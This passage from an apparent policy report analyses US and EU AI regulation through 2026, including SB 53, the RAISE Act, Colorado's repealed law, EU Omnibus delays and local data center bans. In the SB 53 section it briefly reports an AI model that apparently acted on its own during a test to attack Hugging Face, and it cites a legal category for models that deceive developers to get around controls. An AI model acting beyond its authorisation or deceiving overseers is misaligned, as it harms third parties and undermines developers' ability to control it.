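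The Senate can also reach large majorities on bills that affect AI less directly. On November 9, it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protection from the electricity costs of data centers. The vote only allowed senators to start amending the bill, and it is weak evidence of whether the 73 would support a limit on AI models.

### How the attempts to bar state AI laws failed

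The same obstacles can protect existing restrictions. In May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's budget bill, which included a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

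Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, so opponents couldn't use the 60-vote rule to block the freeze on state laws. Cruz tied the freeze to federal broadband money to fit the special rules for such bills. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on subjects such as child safety, but then withdrew her support and proposed removing the freeze.

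The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the freeze. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. Many senators may have objected to this particular freeze but still wanted some federal override.

The Independent reported that Trump renewed his call for a federal override that fall, but Congress hadn't acted on it. Republican leaders considered adding it to the defense bill but left it out. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money.

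The legislative proposals have become narrower each time:

| Proposal | Extent of the override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most state AI laws, for ten years | The Senate removed it |
| Blackburn and Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Five years, with exceptions | Blackburn withdrew |
| FRONTIER Act, June 2026 | State laws on AI development, for three years | Trahan began rewriting it |
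| Revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | Only state laws less strict than the federal one | Still a draft |

The revision could make the bill more popular with Democrats, many of whom disliked the original override. But Democrats already have 41 more House seats than they need to pass a bill. They need Republican votes in the Senate, and an override of state laws is the main thing they could offer Republicans in return for federal audits. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

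### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022 and about 450 in 2023. They included both supporters and opponents of regulation, so the increase doesn't show which side gained.

Election spending is easier to divide into sides. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It opposes strict state AI rules, and its donors include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored an AI safety law in the New York legislature. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Both sides have since raised more.

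There is little evidence that donations buy votes. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of cases, donations had no significant effect or seemed to work against the donor. But those studies can't detect money's influence on bills that never get a vote, and most AI bills never get one. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might also decide not to sponsor a bill.

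Lobbyists who want to prevent a change have an easier job than those who want one. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more resources won only slightly more often, and that policy on most of the issues hadn't changed after four years. In 2025, for example, the Senate's defense bill would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but the final law left this out. Nvidia had lobbied against it, but the White House had opposed it too, so Nvidia's lobbying may not have been decisive.

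### How often majorities get their way

The best-known estimate of how often the government adopts changes the public favors comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014). Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, most from 1981 to 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. Changes favored by a narrow majority happened about 30% of the time, and those favored by 80% happened about 43% of the time.

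In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If AI were typical of the issues Gilens and Page studied, a federal requirement for such standards would have slightly less than an even chance of being adopted within four years. A pause, which 30% supported in the same poll, would have a lower chance. These estimates are very rough because the parties were less divided in the decades Gilens and Page studied and AI is a new issue.

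Gilens and Page also concluded that ordinary citizens have almost no independent influence once the preferences of affluent people and interest groups are taken into account. Other political scientists dispute this. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the same questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Because the two groups usually want the same thing, their separate influence is hard to measure.

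How much people care about an issue also matters. Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) reviewed earlier studies and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases they measured, with a stronger effect on salient issues. Burstein warned that researchers tend to study issues the public already cares about, which makes opinion look more powerful than it is. AI's low rank among the country's problems therefore puts supporters of a law at a disadvantage, even with 86% on their side.

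### Two views of the new Congress

AP expects Democrats to face "an uphill battle" because legislation is slow and Trump opposes anything that might hinder the industry. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their bills with the White House's March framework, but doubts that such bills would satisfy their own voters. A bill that stayed within the framework could become law without limiting frontier models.

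Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential". More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican. Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable goes further and predicts that resistance to regulation will "break dramatically" once opponents realise they can't defend it. He may be right, but as an activist he has an interest in making that prediction. For a pause to survive Trump's veto, 11 Republican senators would have to break with him.

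Purser's forecast is more plausible, because a law requiring audits and incident reports would need the support of only four Republican senators if Trump is willing to sign it. He accepted voluntary auditors in the September accord, so requiring them by law wouldn't be a complete reversal. House Democrats can also demand documents and testimony without any Republican votes. Investigations can't restrict a model, but they could reveal incidents the companies haven't disclosed, which might persuade more Republicans than another open letter would.

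## State and European laws: passed, narrowed and postponed

While Congress debated, several states and the European Union enacted binding AI laws. Most of these laws were weakened or postponed after they were first proposed and before companies had to comply. California, New York and Illinois passed laws specifically about frontier models. Colorado's AI Act covers AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and the EU's AI Act covers both frontier models and AI used in such decisions.

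### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
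| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol | No equivalent |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Published summary of the risk assessment |
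| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Identify customers who could train a covered model | No equivalent |
| Updating the definitions | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
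| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

The most important provision of SB 1047 missing from SB 53 is the ban on releasing dangerous models. If a company discovered that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, SB 1047 would have barred it from releasing the model while an unreasonable risk remained. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of what it found and comply with its own safety framework, but it can release the model if the framework allows it. The company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so SB 53 wouldn't stop a company from dropping a promise like Anthropic's old pledge to pause.

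The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face arguably fits that description. Most of SB 53's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack hurt nobody and began during a test, so OpenAI could at least argue that SB 53 didn't require a report.

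SB 1047 based its largest fines on the cost of the computing power used for training. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or at least $10 million and $30 million for any model that met the $100 million threshold. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. But SB 1047's fines applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, while under SB 53 a company can be fined just for failing to publish a document.

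SB 53 kept some form of SB 1047's safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protections and proposed public computing cluster, CalCompute. It also added a requirement that large developers regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including unreleased ones.

### Who changed sides in California

Newsom's position changed less than the bills did. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models and applied strict standards to even their most basic uses. He then appointed a working group to write a report on frontier models. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had criticised SB 1047, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted.

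Anthropic had asked for changes to SB 1047 and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it. In September 2025, it became the first large AI company to support SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its letter, Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure.

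Senator Scott Wiener also changed his approach. After the veto, his office complained that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public. A year later, it presented SB 53 as a way to turn those commitments into law.

Even so, legislators narrowed SB 53 in its last weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that they did this "to address opposition concerns". They removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed protection for contractors, so an outside tester who reports a danger isn't covered.

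After these cuts, the main trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) still wanted amendments, including 60 days to correct a violation before paying a penalty. The Senate had passed an early version 37 to 0, before Wiener added the transparency duties. The final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### New York cuts its fines, and Illinois adds audits

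The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it the following year, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

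The June version of New York's RAISE Act had barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047. The amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also cut the maximum fines by 90%, which left a limit of $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one. The amendments moved the start of enforcement to January 2027.

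In the exchange, New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, gained broad power to write rules for frontier developers. California's law leaves changes to the definitions to the legislature. The New York department has its own staff and could tighten the state's law without another legislative vote, though a future governor could appoint someone who prefers to loosen it.

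Illinois then went further than either state. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. California had removed the same requirement less than a year earlier.

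The bill met little opposition in the legislature. Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the House voted for it unanimously on May 27. The vote came before the release of Claude Fable 5 and the attack on Hugging Face, so neither can explain the audit requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and trade groups criticised it, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits of Frontier AI*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

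The auditors will check whether a company meets its own safety commitments, which helps explain the companies' support. A company with weak commitments could pass, but the audits would still catch one that published an impressive framework and ignored it, which is hard for outsiders to detect under the California law. The audits may also matter beyond Illinois. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, and a developer is unlikely to run separate safety programs for different states.

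### The Colorado law that never started

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

Colorado spent two years trying to revise its AI law. In August 2025, Governor Jared Polis called a special session, mainly to deal with a state budget shortfall. The agenda also included the AI law, which Polis worried would be expensive for businesses and for state and local governments. Legislators couldn't agree on new wording, so they postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026 (Akin, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025).

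Pressure from outside the state grew during the delay. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws mentioned Colorado's by name. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to have the law declared unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the case, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Musk had supported SB 1047 in 2024, though that bill addressed catastrophes rather than discrimination.

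On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the 2024 act about six weeks before it would have taken effect. The new law starts on January 1, 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It drops the duty of care, the yearly impact assessments and the risk-management programs. Companies instead have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome, correct wrong data and offer meaningful human review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes this as a move from governing systems to informing consumers.

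If a bank's software unfairly rejected applicants from one neighborhood, the 2024 act would have required the bank to look for the problem before anyone complained. The replacement gives rejected applicants an explanation and lets them ask for a person to review the decision. That may help an individual applicant, but someone who sees only one decision can't easily discover a pattern across thousands.

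The replacement law might not take full effect on time either. The state attorney general has to write rules by January 1, 2027, including on what "materially influence" means. LawFuel reported that a court stay applied to this work, but advised companies to assume the January date would hold. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that individuals can't sue and that many of the industries likely to use such software are exempt.

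### Europe delays one part of its AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out while legislators were negotiating, and the European Parliament responded by adding duties for companies that build general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with self-regulation in late 2023, but a version of the duties survived. This is one of the clearest cases of a release changing a binding law, though it depended on luck, because a bill happened to be more than halfway through the legislative process.

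The act entered into force on August 1, 2024, with its duties starting in stages. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council, which represents the member states, gave the package final approval on June 29, 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

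The Omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. It delayed the rules for systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery by a year, to August 2, 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the official aims as reducing the regulatory burden and addressing acknowledged problems in applying the act.

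The same package, whose main purpose was to make compliance easier, also added two prohibitions. From December 2, 2026, nobody may market or use AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal. Legislators added them after the scandal over such images from Grok, much as ChatGPT had prompted changes to the original act. A sudden event seems to have more effect when legislators are already considering a suitable bill.

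The Omnibus didn't postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand information, test a model, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

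These powers are much stronger than those any American state has over frontier models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for such models, a larger role in enforcement. A large fine or an order to withdraw a popular American model would cause a dispute with the Trump administration, so the Commission may hesitate to use its powers fully.

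### Four ways a law loses force

A law can lose its effect through repeal, postponement, narrowing or non-enforcement. Postponement changes only the date when people must start obeying the law. Narrowing reduces the cases it covers, its requirements or its penalties. Non-enforcement means that officials don't apply the law, even though it hasn't been repealed.

| Law | First proposal | Version enacted | Planned start | Actual start | Later change |
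|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, frontier models | SB 1047, 2024, with a release ban and audits | SB 53, September 2025, with neither | January 1, 2026 | As planned | State department advises on the definitions every year from 2027 |
| New York, frontier models | RAISE Act, 2025, with fines up to $30 million | Signed December 2025 | 2026 | Due January 1, 2027 | Narrowed and postponed, March 2026 |
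| Illinois, frontier models | SB 315, modelled on California and New York | July 2026, with audits | January 1, 2027, audits in 2028 | Not yet | None so far |
| Colorado, high-risk systems | SB 24-205, 2024 | Signed May 2024 | February 1, 2026 | Never | Postponed, then repealed for a narrower law due January 1, 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Commission proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 | August 2026 and August 2027 | Due December 2027 and August 2028 | Postponed, July 2026 |
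| EU, general-purpose models | Not in the 2021 proposal | AI Act, 2024 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | As planned | Larger role for the AI Office |

Colorado repealed its act, but the replacement still regulates some of the same decisions. New York kept its RAISE Act but removed the ban on deploying dangerous models. A count of repeals alone would treat only Colorado's law as having failed, although both states removed the most demanding part of their laws.

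How durable a law appears also depends on where the count starts. SB 53 has kept all its provisions since Newsom signed it, so it would appear fully durable in a count of enacted laws. That count would leave out the release ban and the audits, which California dropped before enactment.

Non-enforcement is the easiest to miss because no legislature has to vote for it. The best-known recent example is the American law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. Congress passed it by large majorities, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the order for about a year until the owner completed a deal.

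SB 53 may provide a test of this. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, so without an official case it will remain unclear how strictly the law binds a company to its framework.

### Repairs or concessions?

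Officials usually present these changes as repairs to rules that wouldn't have worked. A more cynical explanation is that public attention faded while companies kept lobbying. The details of each change give some evidence about which is right. A repair should make a rule easier to follow while keeping its aim, whereas a concession to companies should mostly remove the parts that are expensive or risky for them.

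The European delay seems largely meant to fix a practical problem. Companies were supposed to use official technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, but the bodies writing those standards were badly behind schedule. Most of the duties remained. Lobbying probably also contributed to the delay. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year delay for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and no delay for general-purpose models, which suggests that the missing standards mattered more than the request.

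New York's amendments are harder to defend as corrections to a flawed law. A lack of "adequate specificity" is a good reason to rewrite definitions, but it doesn't explain cutting the fines by 90%. Hochul may have had other reasons, such as keeping developers in the state or matching California so that companies faced similar rules in both places.

Following the working group's advice would have made California's bill stricter in at least two respects. The group emphasised independent evaluation, but legislators removed the audits. It also warned against using company size to decide which developers the law covers, since a small developer can build a dangerous model, but legislators quintupled the revenue threshold. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models, yet he signed a bill that exempted small developers from most of its duties. The committee's explanation that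 the cuts were made to address opponents' concerns is more convincing than the idea that each cut made the law work better.

Colorado's experience supports both explanations. Polis doubted the law from the day he signed it, and legislators argued over it for three sessions, which suggests that its drafters had underestimated how hard it would be to apply. But the replacement removed the duty to prevent discrimination instead of making it simpler to enforce, and it passed after a lawsuit and a threat from the White House.

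There is much less evidence that fading attention caused any of this. New York and Colorado weakened their laws in spring 2026, when polls showed worry about AI holding steady or rising. California made its cuts only weeks after the release of GPT-5 put AI back in the headlines. Still, most people may not have followed these particular laws, even if they were worried about AI. Researchers could check this by comparing weekly news coverage of each law with the dates of the amendments and with companies' lobbying reports.

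The time between signing and enforcement may matter more than the news cycle. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, which left opponents little time to change it. Colorado's act had a gap of more than 20 months and the EU's high-risk rules had two years, and legislators postponed both. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also had a two-year wait but started on schedule, so a long gap doesn't always lead to a delay. Demanding laws also tend to get longer gaps, so the demands, rather than the gaps, may provoke the opposition. Illinois's audit requirement starts almost 18 months after signature, and the legislature can amend it throughout 2027.

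## Data centers: where voters did impose limits

In November 2026, American voters approved 17 local bans on some or all new data centers, the buildings that hold the computers for AI and much of the internet. These are the clearest binding limits that public pressure has won during the AI boom, but they apply to buildings, not AI models.

A town controls how its land is used, so a developer usually needs its permission to build a data center. The town can't regulate a model that a company trains in another state and offers online. A local ban also needs much less support than a federal one. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, 212 valid signatures were enough to put a ban on the ballot, whereas a federal ban would need 60 votes in the Senate just to end debate.

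Data centers also burden the people who live near them. KLRD's *Data Centers* (2026), a guide by the Kansas legislature's research staff, cites an estimate that a typical large AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. Data centers tend to cluster, which can strain the local grid, and in 2023 they used about 26% of Virginia's electricity. People all over the world use the AI, while the neighbors put up with the noise and worry about their water and electricity bills. A new model rarely harms one community in this way.

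### Was it 40 of 41, or 33 of 45?

The best count comes from Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 41 local measures on November 3. Voters approved 27 that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them, so 40 of the 41 results went against data centers.

The lower figure of 33 was an incomplete count from a different tracker. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported it early on the morning after the election, when 33 of 45 measures had restrictive results, another six looked likely to, one had failed and five places hadn't reported any votes. The trackers' totals probably differ because they include different measures. Crowell & Moring wrote that voters "passed over 40 ballot measures", which is roughly the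 number of results against data centers but more than the number of restrictions that passed.

The 27 approved measures differ a lot in how much they restrict and for how long:

| Type | Number | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Until the town repeals it |
| Partial ban, often on sites above 25 megawatts | 12 | Until repeal, or for a fixed term |
| Moratorium | 3 | Six months |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Until officials or voters change them |
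| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Until repeal, with a separate vote on each project |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Until repeal |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | No legal force |

One of the partial bans, in Kansas, forbids data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that the ban lasts ten years and only another public vote can reverse it. The three moratoriums, all in Maine, will expire before next summer unless the towns renew them.

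Seven of the 13 defeated measures were also advisory. The other six included four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, that would have opened land to data centers. Rejecting a rezoning leaves the old rules in place, and the developer can apply again.

The 40 of 41 result does not come from a random sample of American towns. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that citizens' petitions accounted for 31 of the 38 measures that had qualified by September, and people seldom collect signatures in a town where they expect to lose. No campaign has won a statewide vote. An Ohio campaign to ban data centers above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 signatures by July 1, missed the deadline and is now aiming for 2027.

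### A ban in Upper Sandusky and a defeat in Harwood

Upper Sandusky's ban began with a $900 million data center that Smartland Energy proposed in 2025. Residents filled public meetings and questioned the approval process until the company withdrew its zoning request. Lawyers at the group Conserve Ohio then drafted a measure to ban data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts.

Angela Huffman, who lives there and heads the advocacy group Farm Action, described the petition in Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Organisers initially heard that 155 signatures would be enough. They submitted 301 on August 3, but officials accepted only 192 and then told them that the city charter required 212. Hours before the deadline, volunteers collected another 50, of which 37 counted. The measure qualified by 17 signatures, and more than 76% of voters approved it.

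Smartland's project was gone before the vote. A similar ban in Sunbury, Ohio, which more than 78% of voters supported, could have a more immediate effect because Amazon had planned to start building a $2 billion data center there in 2028.

The one defeat on November 3 was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure 325 to 105. It would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city could approve large projects, but it would not have banned anything (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

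Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, argued that these rules would also have applied to other businesses and would have cost too much for such a small city. The rules wouldn't have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already developing on 320 acres there. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, said residents had been "blindsided" by how quickly that project went ahead. Many of the 325 may have objected to the paperwork without favoring data centers, so the headline that Harwood voted in favor of them may be misleading.

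The industry won more clearly on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas. About 65% of roughly 1,006 voters voted to let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data center, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The developer, Serverfarm, must repay the bonds and will get a 65% property tax cut for 30 years. It had opened an office in town and given $150,000 to the local schools, which Debra Hobbs, an opponent of the deal, thinks helped win people over.

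In both Harwood and Clarksville, a large data center was already going ahead, and the ballot measure wasn't about whether to stop it. Opposition may be stronger when people can still prevent a project. Two small towns aren't enough to prove this, but it would help explain why Clarksville voted so differently from Sunbury.

### What happened to the statewide pauses

State governments have found pauses harder to pass and easier to end. Maine's legislature voted to pause large data centers until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April 2026. Maine did repeal all of its subsidies for data centers, and was the only state to do so that year, according to CBPP, a think tank that studies state budgets.

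New York became the first state with a data center moratorium on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The order applies to data centers using 50 megawatts or more, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The state's environmental agency can't issue discretionary permits for them unless it had already judged the application complete.

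Hochul's office described this as a one-year pause. But Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order has no one-year limit and ends when the state finishes writing new standards, so the pause could be shorter or longer depending on whether regulators finish before or after their target. The legislature had passed its own bill in June with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts, but as of mid-July it hadn't sent the bill to Hochul.

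Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered two pauses, which news reports often confuse. On August 3, he told regulators and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's electricity grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection. The same day, ERCOT stopped approving new connections of 75 megawatts or more. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers until ERCOT finished the audit.

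The permit pause lasted eight weeks. By November 16, the agency was issuing permits again, although ERCOT's reports weren't due until December 10. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. A developer could therefore get a permit to build a large data center but still be unable to connect it to the grid.

The permit pause also had gaps. Three gas power projects for data centers still got preliminary approval from the agency within days of the September order, as FracTracker and Public Citizen found in a report cited in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). Abbott's press secretary said that "no permits have been approved", which can also be true because a preliminary approval isn't a final permit.

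Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centers. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, she wants to keep projects on hold until legislators write stricter rules. Texas could therefore have a broader pause a few months after Abbott's ended.

### Bills, water and farmland, or fear of AI?

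Most of the evidence on motives concerns data centers' local effects. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) cites a Gallup poll from March in which 70% of Americans disapproved of data centers and 72% of respondents raised environmental or quality-of-life concerns. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he asked people about their problems.

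PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* describes an alliance between conservative farmers and ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups, who share worries about water, pollution and the loss of farmland. In Wisconsin, 62% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*.

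Some data center opponents don't object to AI. Kristin Wade, who works in technology, helped collect signatures against a huge data center campus in Coweta County, Georgia. She told CBS News Atlanta that data centers are "necessary for the future of this country" but belong on land already zoned for industry (*Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*, 2026).

The Annenberg survey provides better evidence. Opposition to local data centers rose sharply during 2026, while demand for AI regulation hardly changed. If fear of AI were the main cause, demand for regulation would probably have risen more.

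Fear of AI could still account for some of the votes. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, acknowledged in WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) that some of the opposition may be linked to concerns about AI. Voters who feared superintelligence had no measure on AI models to vote on, so they might have voted against a nearby data center instead.

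A split-sample experiment could measure this. The pollster would tell half the sample that a proposed building would train AI, and the other half that it would store photos and stream films.

### Did they vote to restrict frontier models?

Landes argues in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that a town voting against a server campus is deciding about permits and costs, and that treating the vote as support for a ban on superintelligence misrepresents both. Vote and poll results support this. Slade and colleagues counted about 266,000 votes on the local measures, 77% of them for limits, while only 30% of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll chose to stop AI development.

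If voters in these towns had the same views on AI as the adults in that poll, at least 47 of the 77 points came from people who did not want to stop AI, even if everyone who did want to stop it voted to limit data centers. The towns may be more hostile to AI than the country as a whole, but they would have to be much more hostile for most of those who voted for the limits to want to stop AI.

The votes are better evidence of how much voters care, because collecting signatures and voting for a specific rule takes more commitment than telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. A campaign for limits on frontier models might attract more of these voters if it talked about electricity bills, but it could lose them if companies agreed to pay for their own power.

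### How much the limits slow AI

Critics of the moratoriums argue that developers will just build elsewhere. Digital Realty, which operates data centers, told Reuters that New York's order would probably push investment out of the state. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned that the investment could even go overseas (Higgins, *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*).

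Both have reasons to oppose a moratorium, but the argument is strong for a single town. A cap of 25 megawatts rules out the kind of campus that frontier companies want. Kern cites an estimate that six buildings at the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, use about 618 megawatts, roughly 25 times the cap. But a company needs only a few such sites and can choose among thousands of towns.

Moving still takes time. Suppose (with invented numbers) that local limits force developers to relocate 10% of planned capacity, and that each move delays that capacity by a year. The average delay across all planned capacity is then 1.2 months. A company could face a much longer delay if it had planned its next big training run at a blocked site, though it could also train on computers it now uses to serve customers.

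Developers would find it harder to relocate if large states closed to new data centers at the same time, so a long pause in Texas would matter far more than another dozen town bans. But it would delay less construction than requests for power suggest. Developers have asked ERCOT for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, and the head of the state's utility commission has said that much of this "will not actually come here".

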